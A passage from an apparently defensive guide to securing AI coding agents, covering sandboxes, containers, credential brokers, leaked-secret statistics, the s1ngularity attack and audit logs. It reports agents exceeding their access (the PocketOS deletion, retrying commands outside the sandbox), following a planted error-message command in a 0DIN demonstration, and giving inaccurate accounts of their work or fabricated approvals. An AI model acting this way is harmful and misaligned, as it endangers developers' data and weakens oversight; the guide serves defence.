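The same sandbox blocks direct internet connections. Commands have to go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests only to approved domains and asks the user about new ones.

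Suppose a sandbox limits only files, and an agent follows a hostile instruction in a downloaded package. The agent can't overwrite the developer's private keys, but with the default settings it can still read them and send them to a stranger. If the sandbox instead limits only the network, the agent can't send the keys directly, but it can add a command to the developer's terminal start-up file. The next time the developer opens a terminal, that command runs outside the sandbox and can send anything. With both limits, the agent can't send the keys or change the start-up file.

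The protection from the network limit depends on which domains are approved. Anyone can upload to a site such as GitHub, so allowing the whole site leaves a way for data to get out. Claude Code's built-in proxy checks the requested domain name but doesn't decrypt the traffic, and Anthropic warns that code inside the sandbox could disguise its real destination. An organisation can instead use a proxy that decrypts and inspects all traffic, but it then has to run that proxy and install its certificate in every sandbox.

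A sandbox also does not affect what reaches the company that runs the model. The harness sends that company the files an agent reads, and only restricting which files the agent can read prevents this.

### Tools that run outside the sandbox

The sandbox just described covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in file tools run outside it, as do hooks and MCP servers, which are separate programs that give an agent extra tools. Anthropic's July 2026 documentation says the same and adds that on native Windows, shell commands also run unsandboxed. Preventing the Windows deletions described above would therefore have required another kind of boundary.

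Permission rules govern the built-in tools and the sandbox governs commands, so a developer can easily protect a file from one and leave it open to the other. The University of Vermont's *claude code permissions sandboxing*, a guide for its own users, warns that a sandbox rule against reading a file doesn't apply to the Read tool. Claude Code does add the paths in permission rules to the sandbox's limits, so the permission rule is the safer one to write first.

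Some commands also run outside the sandbox by design. Developers can exempt programs that don't work inside it. When the sandbox causes a command to fail, the agent may ask to run it again outside, and the request goes through the normal permission process. These retries are convenient, but an agent trying to get past an error can end up asking for exactly the access the sandbox refused, and people approve most prompts. The `allowUnsandboxedCommands` setting can turn off these retries.

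The sandbox may fail to start. As of May 2026, Claude Code then showed a warning and ran the commands without its protection, unless someone had set `sandbox.failIfUnavailable`. On an unattended machine, there may be nobody to see the warning.

### Containers, virtual machines and separate accounts

Putting the whole harness behind the boundary closes most of these gaps, because the file tools, hooks and MCP servers then have the same limits as the commands. The main options differ in how much they separate and how much work they take:

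| Boundary | What it blocks | Cost | Usual gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox around shell commands | Writes outside approved folders, unapproved domains | Low | File tools, hooks and MCP servers run outside |
| Sandbox around the whole harness | The same, for all local tools | Some configuration | Harness settings may have to stay writable |
| Container | Files that nobody has mounted, and the network if a firewall is set up | Docker or similar, an image to maintain | Writable mounts, shared kernel |
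| Virtual machine | Everything on the host except what is shared with it | More memory and disk, another system to maintain | Shared folders, credentials copied inside |
| Separate user account | Files closed to that account | Tools and file permissions to set up twice | Network stays open, as do files that any account can read |

For the second option, Anthropic offers a package called the sandbox runtime, which was still a preview in November 2026. It uses the same operating-system features as the command sandbox. But Claude Code needs to write to its own settings folder, so an agent may be able to leave a hook or permission rule there that takes effect outside the sandbox at the next launch. Anthropic advises separately blocking the files that hold these settings. On Linux, the runtime lists protected paths only at launch, so it can miss a repository that the agent clones during the session.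 On a Mac, it checks each write as it happens.

A container gives the agent its own view of the disk, which includes only the folders the developer has mounted, so the home directory is absent unless somebody mounts it. Anthropic publishes an example container for code editors with a firewall that blocks every destination not on a list. The agent can still delete the project, because the project folder normally has to be writable.

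Containers also don't combine well with worktrees. A worktree depends on the main repository's `.git` folder, so the developer has to mount that folder in the container too. Chaplinsky points out that a hook the agent writes there will later run on the host. A separate clone avoids this, as long as the developer fetches the agent's commits into another repository and doesn't run Git in the agent's folder.

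Containers share the host's kernel, so a serious flaw in that kernel could let a process escape the container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes it the strongest separation available on one computer. Docker Sandboxes, for example, is a free product that runs agents in small virtual machines, each starting with its own copy of Docker. Cloud sessions move the virtual machine to a provider's servers, which protects the developer's computer very well but requires sending the code there.

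A separate user account is the oldest of these methods and needs no special software. The operating system applies the same file permissions that keep two people's files apart on a shared computer, and the agent's account starts without the developer's saved logins. However, the permissions have to be right everywhere. At the Mythic Society, a restricted account apparently didn't protect the Windows drives.

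### Fewer prompts, and what the boundary is for

Sandboxes were partly meant to save developers from approval fatigue. If a command can't do much harm, the harness can run it without asking. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, though this doesn't show that fewer accidents happened. Anthropic did not explain how it measured the reduction or how many people were involved, and its 2026 sandbox documentation gives no newer figure.

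Auto mode's classifier has since removed many of the same prompts, so the sandbox is now more useful as a second line of defence against dangerous commands that the classifier lets through. Anthropic treats the sandbox as optional in auto mode. For sessions that bypass permissions altogether, it says to always use a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime, and it considers the sandbox around shell commands insufficient. It is unclear how many developers follow that advice.

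When several agents share a single container around the whole project, the container protects the rest of the computer, but one agent can still remove the others' worktrees, as happened at Mergify. To be protected from each other, the agents each need their own sandbox, with write access to their own folder and as little else as possible.

No local boundary controls what a remote service does after accepting a request. At PocketOS, a sandbox would have prevented the deletion only if it had blocked access to Railway's API or kept the agent from reading the file that contained the token.

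## Letting agents use credentials they cannot read

A coding agent often needs secrets to do its work, such as a GitHub token to open a pull request or a payment company's key to test a payment page. But a secret within the agent's reach can end up in a log or a public commit, and the agent may use it for something nobody asked for, as one did with the broad token at PocketOS. Developers therefore try to hide the secrets an agent doesn't need and let it use the others without seeing them.

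### How secrets reach an agent

Most web projects keep their local passwords and keys in a file named `.env`. An agent trying to find out why a test can't reach the database has a good reason to open it. If it does, the contents go to the company that runs the model, and usually into the session's log.

An agent can receive environment variables without reading any file. The harness inherits them from the developer's terminal and passes them to the commands it starts. Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem* reports that this includes commands in Claude Code's sandbox. If a developer once added a production token to a terminal start-up file, every agent they have since started from a terminal has received it.

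Command-line tools save their logins in the home directory. According to the June 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, sandboxed commands can read the AWS credentials file and the folder of SSH keys by default. A later edition, which mentions version 2.1.285, describes the same default.

An agent can receive secrets without looking for them. A failed database connection may print the full address, including the password, and a program in debug mode may log its request headers. A code editor connected to Claude Code shares the open file and any selected text, so a developer who opens `.env` to check a setting may pass it to the agent. New worktrees often contain their own copy of `.env`, made by a setup script.

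The agent's own configuration can contain secrets too. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 24,008 different secrets in configuration files for MCP servers on public GitHub in 2025. Of these, 2,117 worked when the company tested them. The report attributes the exposed secrets partly to official setup guides, which often tell developers to write the key directly into the file.

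The same secret often exists in many places. GitGuardian examined data from Shai-Hulud 2, a November 2025 attack that spread through npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and collected secrets from infected machines. The company found 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 machines, and at least 3,760 of those secrets were still valid. Each valid secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as shell settings, build output and tool caches. A developer who removes secrets only from `.env` will therefore probably miss several copies.

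The full report says about 30% of the machines held more than ten secrets, while GitGuardian's web page says 44%. The page's counts support 44%, since 3,074 of the 6,943 machines held more than ten. The 30% figure fits the share with more than 20. Neither figure describes a typical laptop, because 59% of the machines were build servers.

### Why .gitignore doesn't hide a file

Developers usually list `.env` in `.gitignore`, which keeps the passwords out of ordinary commits. The list has no effect on other programs, because Git doesn't change the file's permissions or contents:

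```sh
git check-ignore .env    # prints ".env": Git will leave the file out of commits
cat .env                 # prints the passwords
```

An agent can open a Git-ignored file by name, although some search programs skip such files and can make them seem inaccessible. A `.claudeignore` file doesn't prevent access either, because Claude Code ignores it, according to Anthropic's permissions documentation (in an edition that mentions version 2.1.292).

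Listing a file in `.gitignore` also doesn't protect secrets copied out of that file. An agent that has read a database password may write it into a test script to get the test running. Git tracks that script, so the password goes into the next commit unless somebody notices it in the diff.

### Leaked secrets in AI-assisted commits

In 2025, GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits, 34% more than in 2024. The number of commits grew by about 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly. About 32% of the internal repositories that GitGuardian monitored contained at least one secret, compared with 5.6% of public ones. An agent that works on a company's private code is therefore fairly likely to come across a secret.

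Secrets leaked in 3.2% of commits that named Claude Code as co-author, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The monthly rate for Claude Code commits peaked in August 2025 at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the rate for human-only commits. By December it had fallen to 13 per 1,000, about the same as the human rate.

The two sets of figures are inconsistent. The yearly average of 3.2% is slightly higher than the highest month's 31 per 1,000, which an average can't be. The share of leaking commits should also be the lower number, because a commit can contain several secrets. GitGuardian must have counted the two sets differently. The claim that the gap had closed by December seems safer than any exact multiple.

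Longer commits may explain much of the gap while it lasted. From April onwards, Claude Code's commits averaged about twice as many lines as human ones, so each had more lines that could contain a secret. GitGuardian credits the later decline partly to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, but the rate had started to fall before then. The company sells secret detection and so benefits from alarming numbers, though it also stresses that a person still decides what to commit and push. Its summary warns against reading the gap as a simple failure of the tool.

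### The s1ngularity attack

In August 2025, attackers used developers' own coding agents to look for secrets. They had gained control of Nx, a popular build tool for JavaScript projects, and published malicious versions to npm on 26 August. Estimates of Nx's weekly downloads range from over 3.5 million (The Hacker News, 2025) to 4.6 million (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025, *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*). *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025) reports that the malicious versions stayed online for just over five hours.

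When a developer installed one of them, npm automatically ran a script that came with it. The script searched the computer for tokens, private keys and cryptocurrency wallets. According to GitLab's advisory *CVE-2025-10894* (2025), it then posted what it found to a repository under the victim's GitHub account. It also used the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, if they were installed, to help with the search. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* reports that the attackers stole thousands of credentials.

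The script already ran with the developer's full access and could read the same files, so the agents did not let the attackers in. The agents probably saved them some work in deciding where to look. Okta compares this with attackers' older habit of using trusted programs already on the machine.

A rule in the agent's settings would have done little, because the script could read the files itself. A sandbox could have helped if an agent had installed Nx inside it, with the credential files hidden and GitHub blocked. The surest protection was to keep valuable secrets off the machine.

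An agent can also give an attacker access. *Claude Code sandbox* (Reehals, 2026) describes a June 2026 demonstration by 0DIN, a security team at Mozilla. The team built a repository that contained no malicious code, so even a careful reading of it would not have revealed the attack. When setup failed, the error message suggested a command. The agent ran it to fix the problem, and the command fetched harmful code from elsewhere. That code ran with the developer's access to environment variables and keys.

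### Rules against reading a file

The easiest defence to add is a permission rule that stops the agent from reading a path. In Claude Code, the deny rule `Read(.env)` covers every file named `.env` in the current folder and its subfolders, along with links to those files. It stops the built-in tools from reading, searching or editing them, and it also applies when the developer mentions one in a prompt or a connected editor shares one.

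The rule only partly covers shell commands. Claude Code applies it to common commands that name the file, such as `cat .env`. According to Anthropic, the rule does not stop a search of the whole folder, which can print lines from `.env` without naming it, or a Python script that opens the file itself.

The path in a rule is easy to get wrong. A full path must start with two slashes, not one as in a terminal. In a developer's personal settings, `Read(/secrets/**)` protects a folder inside `~/.claude` and leaves the project's own `secrets` folder open. A developer can test a rule by putting a fake password in a file it should protect and asking the agent to read that file.

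### Sandbox rules for files and variables

A sandbox rule can stop scripts from reading credentials. Claude Code has a separate setting, `sandbox.credentials`, where the developer lists files to block and environment variables to remove before each sandboxed command. Anthropic supplies no built-in list, so any unlisted secret stays readable.

For the web shop, the project's settings might contain:

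```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Read(.env)", "Read(~/.aws/**)", "Read(~/.ssh/**)"]
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "credentials": {
      "files": [
        { "path": "./.env", "mode": "deny" },
        { "path": "~/.aws", "mode": "deny" },
        { "path": "~/.ssh", "mode": "deny" }
      ],
      "envVars": [
        { "name": "GITHUB_TOKEN", "mode": "deny" },
        { "name": "PAYMENT_KEY", "mode": "deny" }
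      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The files appear twice because the two kinds of rule cover different tools:

| Rule | Built-in Read tool | Shell command that names the file | Script that opens the file | Environment variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Read` deny rule, sandbox off | Blocked | Blocked if Claude Code recognises the command | Open | Open |
| `Read` deny rule, sandbox on | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Open |
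| Sandbox rule on a file | Open | Blocked | Blocked | Open |
| Sandbox rule on a variable | No effect on files | No effect on files | No effect on files | Removed |

Reehals says that a permission rule does not stop a sandboxed command from reading the file, which would make the second row wrong, but Anthropic's documentation from the same month and the later edition both contradict this. Listing a file in both places is still sensible. If one settings file has a deny entry under `sandbox.credentials`, no other settings file can cancel it.

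Developers can also block reads of the whole home directory and then allow only the project, which protects logins saved by tools they have forgotten about. Reehals points out that allowing the project makes its `.env` readable again, so developers need to block that file separately.

These rules don't cover commands that run outside the sandbox, which often include programs that handle credentials. On a Mac, GitHub's command-line tool and Terraform may fail inside the sandbox, so Anthropic suggests running them outside, where they have the developer's full access and saved logins. A separate setting, `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB`, strips credentials from the environment of every program that Claude Code starts, sandboxed or not.

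The bigger drawback is that blocking a secret also prevents its legitimate use. Without `PAYMENT_KEY`, the agent can't test the payment page. A developer who needs that test may put the key back, and the agent can then read it again.

### Giving a secret to one program

A secrets manager can supply a secret to a single program at the moment it starts, so that no `.env` file has to exist. Infisical, an open-source secrets manager, does this with its `run` command:

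```sh
infisical run --env=dev -- npm start
```

Infisical fetches the project's development secrets and starts the web shop with them set as environment variables, which any programs the shop starts also inherit. The secrets never enter the project folder, so the agent can't come across them in a search and no script copies them into a new worktree.

But the agent writes the program, and the program can read its own environment variables. Suppose the developer starts the web shop this way in a separate terminal, and its server reloads the code after every edit. The agent adds a line that logs the whole configuration, to find out why a payment fails. The server runs that line and writes the real key to a log, which the agent reads next. This can happen without any hostile instruction. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* (September 2026 edition) warns of the same risk when someone injects a stored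 secret into the agent's environment.

On Linux, a process can usually also read the environment variables of other processes running under the same account. In Manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user for approval before it runs the process-listing command `ps` with options that could print these variables.

If the agent can run `infisical run`, it can give the secrets to any program it starts, and Infisical's saved login becomes one more credential to protect. Injection works best when the developer or a build server starts the program and the agent can't change the code that runs with the secret. A deployment script on a build server can meet both conditions, but a development server rarely does.

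### One request through a credential broker

A credential broker keeps the real secret in a process outside the agent's sandbox. Commands inside the sandbox receive a meaningless placeholder string instead.

Suppose the agent has finished the login page and wants to open a pull request. Its command sends a request to GitHub, which begins like this:

```http
POST /repos/ana/shop/pulls HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com
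Authorization: Bearer placeholder-4821
```

The last line should hold a GitHub token but has only the placeholder. The request then goes through these steps:

1. The sandbox has no direct route to the internet, so the request arrives at the broker.
2. The broker checks the destination. It may use this token only with `api.github.com`, so the request passes.
3. It checks the permission. Its rules let this session create pull requests in `ana/shop`, but not delete the repository or change who has access to it.
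4. It replaces `placeholder-4821` with the real token and forwards the request to GitHub over its own encrypted connection.
5. GitHub creates the pull request and sends a reply with its number. The broker returns the reply to the agent's command.

The agent can use the real token but never holds it, so if instructions on a hostile web page lead the agent to send its token elsewhere, the recipient gets only `placeholder-4821`, which no service accepts. The broker can also record every request, and the developer can replace the token in one place.

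Since 2026, Claude Code has offered a version of this called masking. The developer marks a variable or file as masked and lists the hosts that may receive the real value. Each session gets its own placeholder. A repository's own settings can't turn masking on, because otherwise a downloaded project's settings could send the developer's token to any host they listed. Claude Code's proxy uses only the host to decide whether to send the real value, so the check in step 3 needs a stricter broker or a token that GitHub itself limits.

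The developer has to set masking up carefully. If the developer doesn't list hosts, the proxy puts the real value into requests to every domain the sandbox allows. For a file that contains settings as well as the secret, the developer writes a pattern that matches the secret. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default gives a warning and leaves the real file readable. On a Mac, Claude Code blocks masked files altogether, so tools that need them stop working.

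### Encrypted traffic and databases

The broker has to decrypt a request before it can insert the secret, so programs in the sandbox have to trust the broker's certificate. This decryption is still experimental in Claude Code. If the developer forgets to turn it on, GitHub receives the placeholder and rejects the request, but the secret isn't exposed.

Requests to Amazon's cloud are harder to handle, because programs sign each request with the secret key instead of sending the key. A signature made with a placeholder is invalid, so Claude Code's proxy computes a new one with the real key. It can't do this for some kinds of request, such as streaming uploads.

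Most database clients can't use this kind of broker because they don't use HTTP and they ignore proxy settings. For the same reasons, they can't connect at all from inside Claude Code's sandbox. The password in `DATABASE_URL`, often the most dangerous secret in a project, is therefore also among the hardest to broker.

Anthropic's guide to secure deployment suggests a custom tool for such cases. The agent calls a tool such as "run this query", and a service outside the sandbox connects to the database with the real password and returns the rows. This avoids the need to decrypt traffic, but someone has to write and maintain the tool, and it protects the data only as well as it checks the queries.

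### Anthropic's Git proxy and OpenAI's two keys

Anthropic uses a broker for Claude Code on the web, which runs each session in a sandbox on the company's servers. Git inside the sandbox logs in to a proxy with a limited credential. When the agent pushes commits, the proxy checks this credential and the content of the request, including whether the push goes to the branch set for that session. It then attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the push.

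This proxy checks the branch as well as the host, so it stops an agent that mistakenly tries to push to `main`. A check by host alone would let that push through, because the agent would be using the right host and a valid login. The agent can still push bad code to its own branch, where a reviewer has to catch it.

OpenAI's guidance for companies that build their own agent services separates credentials by what each can do. The company's application key, which can start sessions and run the model, stays outside the agent's environment. The environment gets a second key that can only connect it to OpenAI's service. OpenAI says that code written by the agent can read this second key, and accepts this because the key permits nothing else. For other companies' services, OpenAI recommends a broker.

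A broker also has to recognise the agent, so the sandbox often still contains a credential the agent can read. Both companies make that credential nearly useless outside the sandbox.

### Can an agent read whatever it can use?

People often object that hiding a secret from an agent is pointless, because an agent that can use a secret can also read it. This is true of most of the simpler defences. If the agent controls a program that holds the secret, it can make the program reveal it. For example, a rule may forbid the agent from reading `.env`, but if the test suite loads that file, the agent can add a line to a test that prints the password. The rule applies to the test only if a sandbox enforces it, and then the test can't load the password either.

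The rules are still useful against accidents, though not against hostile text, because most exposures probably come from a casual look at a file.

A broker defeats the objection because the program that holds the secret doesn't run the agent's code. The agent can only send it requests, much as a customer can ask a bank for a transfer without being able to open the vault. This depends on a few conditions:

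- The agent must not be able to read the broker's files or change its rules. A broker that runs under the developer's account next to an unsandboxed agent fails this test.
- The service must not send the secret back. Some services have a page that repeats the headers of a request, which would show the real token in the reply.
- The agent must not be able to obtain a new secret through the broker. Many cloud services let an account create further access keys, and the agent could read such a key in the reply.

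An agent can still misuse a credential it cannot read. At PocketOS, a broker that checked only each request's destination would have hidden the Railway token from the agent but still forwarded the deletion request. To prevent the deletion, the broker would also have had to refuse deletion requests.

Anthropic also warns about agents with broad credentials for an allowed domain. If a brokered GitHub token can create public repositories, an agent could use it to publish a company's private code without ever reading the token.

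### Narrow scope, short lifetimes and development credentials

Since a broker can't prevent misuse, the credential behind it should permit as little as possible. The agent that opens pull requests for the web shop needs a token for one repository, with permission to push branches and create pull requests. GitHub calls this a fine-grained token. Older personal access tokens usually cover every repository the developer can reach and still seem to be more common. GitGuardian counted 581 personal access tokens and 104 fine-grained ones among the valid GitHub tokens from the Shai-Hulud 2 machines.

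The service enforces a token's scope, so the limit holds even if the agent gets around the harness, the sandbox and the broker. Scope is also the only one of these controls that would still have protected PocketOS after someone left the token in the wrong file. But many services offer only coarse choices of scope, or none that the customer notices, as happened at PocketOS.

A short lifetime limits how long a leaked secret is useful. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets leaked on public GitHub that had been valid in 2022, and 64% still worked. The company says teams avoid replacing a secret when they don't know what will break. A token that expires after an hour avoids most of this problem, because programs that use it already have to fetch a new one regularly.

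The s1ngularity attack also began with a stolen token. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings From Recent Npm Supply Chain Compromises* (2025), a flaw in an automated GitHub workflow let the attackers take the Nx project's npm publishing token, which they used to publish the malicious versions. A token that expired at the end of each release would have been much harder to steal and use later.

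Short lifetimes do nothing about misuse during the session itself, such as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

Separate development credentials limit the damage from both leaks and misuse. Formal considers it especially valuable to use different credentials for development, staging and production, because a lot of software can't run without secrets. Payment companies generally offer test keys that move no real money. A local database can have a password that opens nothing else, so it hardly matters if the agent reads it. This is usually the best option for databases, because their credentials are so hard to broker.

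Staging and development environments have to be separate from production in both access and data. A staging token that can also delete production storage gives no protection, whatever its name. A development database that holds a copy of real customer records doesn't protect them either, because an agent could leak the copy.

For an ordinary project, this suggests starting with development credentials, which are easy to set up and make the other controls less urgent. Deny rules and sandbox rules then keep the agent away from the developer's personal logins. A broker is worth setting up for the few powerful credentials that an agent must use, such as a token for pushing code.

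If a powerful secret has appeared in an agent's conversation or log, the developer should revoke it and create a new one. Deleting the text isn't enough, because copies may already exist elsewhere.

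## Recording what an agent did

When an agent causes damage despite the other controls, the developer has to find out what happened before repairing it. A good record answers five questions:

- Which request led to the action?
- What exactly ran?
- Who or what approved it?
- What did it change?
- What was there before?

The last answer determines what to restore. At DataTalks.Club, for example, Grigorev used Amazon's event log to identify a specific snapshot to ask support staff about.

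No single record answers all five questions, so an investigation usually combines several:

| Record | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcript | Prompts, tool calls, their output and the agent's replies | Effects that no tool reported |
| Tool-call events | Time, user, tool, approval and success of each call | File contents and output, and by default the commands too |
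| Git commits | Tracked files before and after a change | Uncommitted work, ignored files, the commands that ran |
| Git reflog | Each move of a branch, with the time | The program that moved it |
| Database or provider audit log | Requests that reached the service, and the login used | The prompt, and anything on the developer's machine |

### Session transcripts

Claude Code saves each session as a file in the developer's home directory. According to the unofficial guide *Claude Code Transcript Format*, each line of the file has a timestamp, a session ID, the current folder, the Git branch and a link to the message before it. Prompts and tool results appear in order, so the transcript is usually the best place to start when working out what the agent did.

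A transcript contains only what passed through the harness. If the agent runs a cleanup script that prints nothing, the transcript shows the command but not the names of the deleted files. The transcript may also be deleted before someone needs it. Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, according to an edition of Anthropic's *claude directory* that mentions version 2.1.288. An unsandboxed agent with the developer's permissions could delete or edit them sooner.

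### One tool call as a telemetry event

A company with many developers can collect records centrally instead. Claude Code can send an event for each tool call to a server in OpenTelemetry, a common format for monitoring data. This is off by default. The September 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Monitoring* lists the fields. If the login agent from the web shop example commits its work, the event might look like this, with invented values and shortened IDs:

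```json
{
  "event.name": "tool_result",
  "event.timestamp": "2026-09-21T10:04:31Z",
  "session.id": "5b0e77",
  "prompt.id": "c41d09",
  "user.email": "ana@example.com",
  "tool_name": "Bash",
  "tool_use_id": "toolu_018",
  "tool_parameters": {
    "full_command": "git commit -am 'Fix session expiry'",
    "git_commit_id": "9d3e7c1",
    "git_branch": "agent/login"
  },
  "decision_type": "accept",
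  "decision_source": "user_temporary",
  "success": "true",
  "duration_ms": 184
}
```

All events that follow from one user prompt have the same `prompt.id`, so searching for that ID returns the request and everything the agent did in response. The value `user_temporary` means Ana chose "Yes" when the harness asked. The commit ID can be used to find the diff, and the commit before it contains the earlier state.

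Few commands leave a complete record of what they changed. A logged event for `rm -rf build` would include the command but not a list of the files it deleted. A status of `success` only means that the command finished without an error, which can happen even when it deletes the wrong folder.

With the default settings, the event wouldn't include the command or the commit. The company would know that Ana's session had run a shell command at 10:04, but not which one. To record the command and the commit, an administrator has to set `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS`.

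Claude Code creates a `tool_result` event only after a tool finishes. If someone shuts the machine down to stop a deletion, as happened at the Mythic Society, that event may never be created. A separate `tool_decision` event records each approval or refusal as it happens, so it is better evidence. Claude Code sends events in batches, every five seconds by default, so a sudden shutdown may lose the most recent ones.

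The approval field doesn't always identify what allowed an action. The value `config` covers allow rules, the current permission mode and approvals the user gave earlier in the session, and the event doesn't show which of these applied. It also covers permission requests that failed for technical reasons. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code recorded those failures as `user_reject`, so an investigator could have wrongly concluded that the user had refused. Anthropic describes newer fields for its desktop agent, Cowork, that record the permission mode and the classifier's verdict. These fields help distinguish a model's approval from a person's.

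Claude Code doesn't have its own user account, so its log events are recorded under the name of the developer who started the session. If the developer logs in with an API key instead of a Claude account, the only identifiers in the events are a session ID and a random ID for the installation. The company then has to add developers' names itself.

### Commits and the reflog

For code, a developer can answer the last two questions well by comparing a commit with the one before it. The commit doesn't include the commands that produced the change. Git also takes the author's name from its settings, so an agent's commits normally appear under the developer's name.

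The reflog is Git's local list of the commits that a branch or `HEAD` has pointed to. Each entry has the old and new commit, the time and a short reason for the change. The reflog includes operations that leave no trace in the project's history, such as a reset to an earlier commit. Developers use it to recover lost commits. It doesn't include uncommitted edits, and a push doesn't copy it to the server. By default, Git keeps entries for 90 days, or 30 if the commit no longer belongs to the branch.

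### The report of a reset every ten minutes

In March 2026, a developer reported on GitHub that Claude Code was discarding uncommitted work every ten minutes by running `git reset --hard origin/main`. A post on the forum Hacker News repeated the claim on 29 March under the title *Claude Code runs Git reset –hard origin/main against project repo every 10 mins*.

The reflog was the main evidence. According to Bob (2026), in *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent*, it held more than 95 entries at exact ten-minute intervals. They would have looked roughly like this:

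```
4f1c2ab HEAD@{2026-03-29 14:20:07}: reset: moving to origin/main
4f1c2ab HEAD@{2026-03-29 14:10:07}: reset: moving to origin/main
4f1c2ab HEAD@{2026-03-29 14:00:07}: reset: moving to origin/main
```

Entries like these are good evidence that something was resetting the repository, and they record when. The regular interval suggests a timer, since neither a person nor a model responding to prompts would be so consistent. But the entries don't identify the program responsible. The developer blamed Claude Code because process monitoring had found no separate Git process at the time of the resets.

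That inference was wrong. In a later update, quoted on Hacker News, the developer traced the resets to "a bug in a tool I built that was running locally for testing". The tool reset its working folder to match the server each time it checked for changes. The copy of Bob's 30 March article on its site still names Claude Code as the cause.

Commenters had pointed out weaknesses in the evidence. The monitoring had checked for Git processes every tenth of a second, and many Git commands finish faster than that. One commenter suggested replacing `git` with a small script that logs each call before running the real program. Another asked why the developer hadn't closed Claude Code for ten minutes to see whether the resets continued, which would probably have shown whether Claude Code was causing them.

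A similar loss in Cursor seems to have been caused by the editor rather than the agent. In *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD during active agent session*, a forum user, Dmitry_Razumovskiy, reported that uncommitted changes had vanished. Cursor's team replied that this appeared to be a bug in one of the editor's internal operations and asked for the list of stashed changes to help find the trigger. Such an operation may never appear in a transcript, because the agent didn't request it.

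### Audit logs of databases and cloud providers

A remote service can log the requests it receives. This log is the best evidence of what happened to remote data, because the service writes it and it covers every route to the service. It includes deletions even when they were hidden inside a script.

Services differ in what they log by default. Amazon's CloudTrail records requests that manage resources, such as deleting a database, but records access to individual stored files only if the customer turns that on. PostgreSQL normally logs statements that fail but not successful ones, so an agent's mistaken `DELETE` would leave no entry unless someone had already changed the settings.

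These logs record the login or token, not the agent or the prompt. If an agent uses the developer's login, the provider can't easily tell their actions apart. If a whole application shares one database account, even the developer's name is missing. Giving each agent its own credential solves much of this and makes the agent's access easy to revoke. For companies that run Claude Code's cloud sessions on their own servers, Anthropic's *Claude Code Docs* describes a token that other services can check to confirm that a request came from a session.

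A proxy between the agent and the internet can record some of what other logs miss. Anthropic recommends logging all traffic there. But unless the proxy decrypts an encrypted request, the log shows little more than which site the agent contacted.

### Why an agent's own account is weak evidence

The harness writes a log entry when an action occurs, based on the request it carried out. Developers often start by asking the agent what it did, but the answer is generated text, like the PocketOS agent's "confession", and can be wrong. Replit's agent, for instance, wrongly told a user that deleted data couldn't be recovered.

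Agents also don't reliably keep records when asked to. In *Working With Claude Code Transcripts*, a developer describes asking Claude to save its own transcripts. Claude sometimes forgot and sometimes wrote summaries instead. The harness had been saving complete transcripts the whole time, but Claude didn't mention this despite repeated questions.

Generated text can contain approvals that nobody gave. According to Anthropic's release notes for Claude Code, the notifications that background tasks send to the agent now state that no human input has occurred, to prevent the agent from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". An investigator should therefore check approvals against the decision events. Events can also contain the model's own text, such as the description it writes for a shell command, and the command itself is better evidence than that description.

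### Linking sessions to commits

Months after a merge, a developer may want to know why an agent wrote a particular line. The commit has the line and a short message, but the prompt and the rejected alternatives are in the transcript. Several products now try to link commits to transcripts.

The simplest way to link a commit to an agent is a line in the commit message. Claude Code's co-author line, which GitGuardian used to count Claude Code's commits, identifies the product but not the session. According to Anthropic's release notes, commits and pull requests from web sessions, and from local sessions that the developer controls remotely, can also include a link to the session. Developers can omit this link with the `attribution.sessionUrl` setting. They can also find and resume a session from its pull request, for example with `claude --from-pr 1234`.

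For other sessions, a developer can add the ID by hand or with a script:

```sh
git commit -m "Fix session expiry" --trailer "Agent-Session: 5b0e77"
```

Git can also attach a note to an existing commit without changing the commit, but it doesn't push notes to the server by default.

A commit ID in a telemetry event also links the commit to the agent's session, without changing the commit message. This link is more fragile than a session ID in the message. If someone rebases the branch or squashes its commits into one before merging, the final commits have new IDs that no longer match the one in the event. A session ID in the message usually survives a rebase, though a squash may drop it.

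None of these links helps once the transcript is gone. With the default retention period, a commit from January may point to a local session that Claude Code deleted in February. A team that wants to keep the explanation should put the important parts in the pull request.

### Keeping records out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own log can damage the evidence, most likely by accident. For example, a cleanup that deletes too much of the home directory may also delete the transcripts. The best protection is to send each entry to another machine as soon as possible, using a login that can add entries but not change or delete them. Many cloud storage services can also block deletion for a fixed period, even by the account's owner.

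The log destination needs protection too. In Claude Code, administrators can set the telemetry server's address in settings that developers can't override, although before version 2.1.217 a developer's own settings could still redirect some of the data. Administrators also have to turn on the export in those settings, because otherwise a developer, or an agent that edits the developer's settings, can turn it off. Claude Code doesn't pass its telemetry settings to the commands it runs, so they don't automatically inherit the login for the log server.

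### A hash chain of three entries

Hash chaining makes later changes to a log detectable. A hash is a short value that a program calculates from some data, and a good hash function makes it practically impossible to find different data with the same hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash is calculated from both the entry and the previous entry's hash.

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are too long to work out by hand. A toy version can multiply the previous hash by 7, add the entry's time and number, and keep the last three digits. Suppose an agent reads 3 files at 10:02, deletes 480 database rows at 10:04 and runs 40 tests at 10:05:

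| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02, read 3 files | 0 × 7 + 1002 + 3 = 1005 | 005 |
| 10:04, deleted 480 rows | 5 × 7 + 1004 + 480 = 1519 | 519 |
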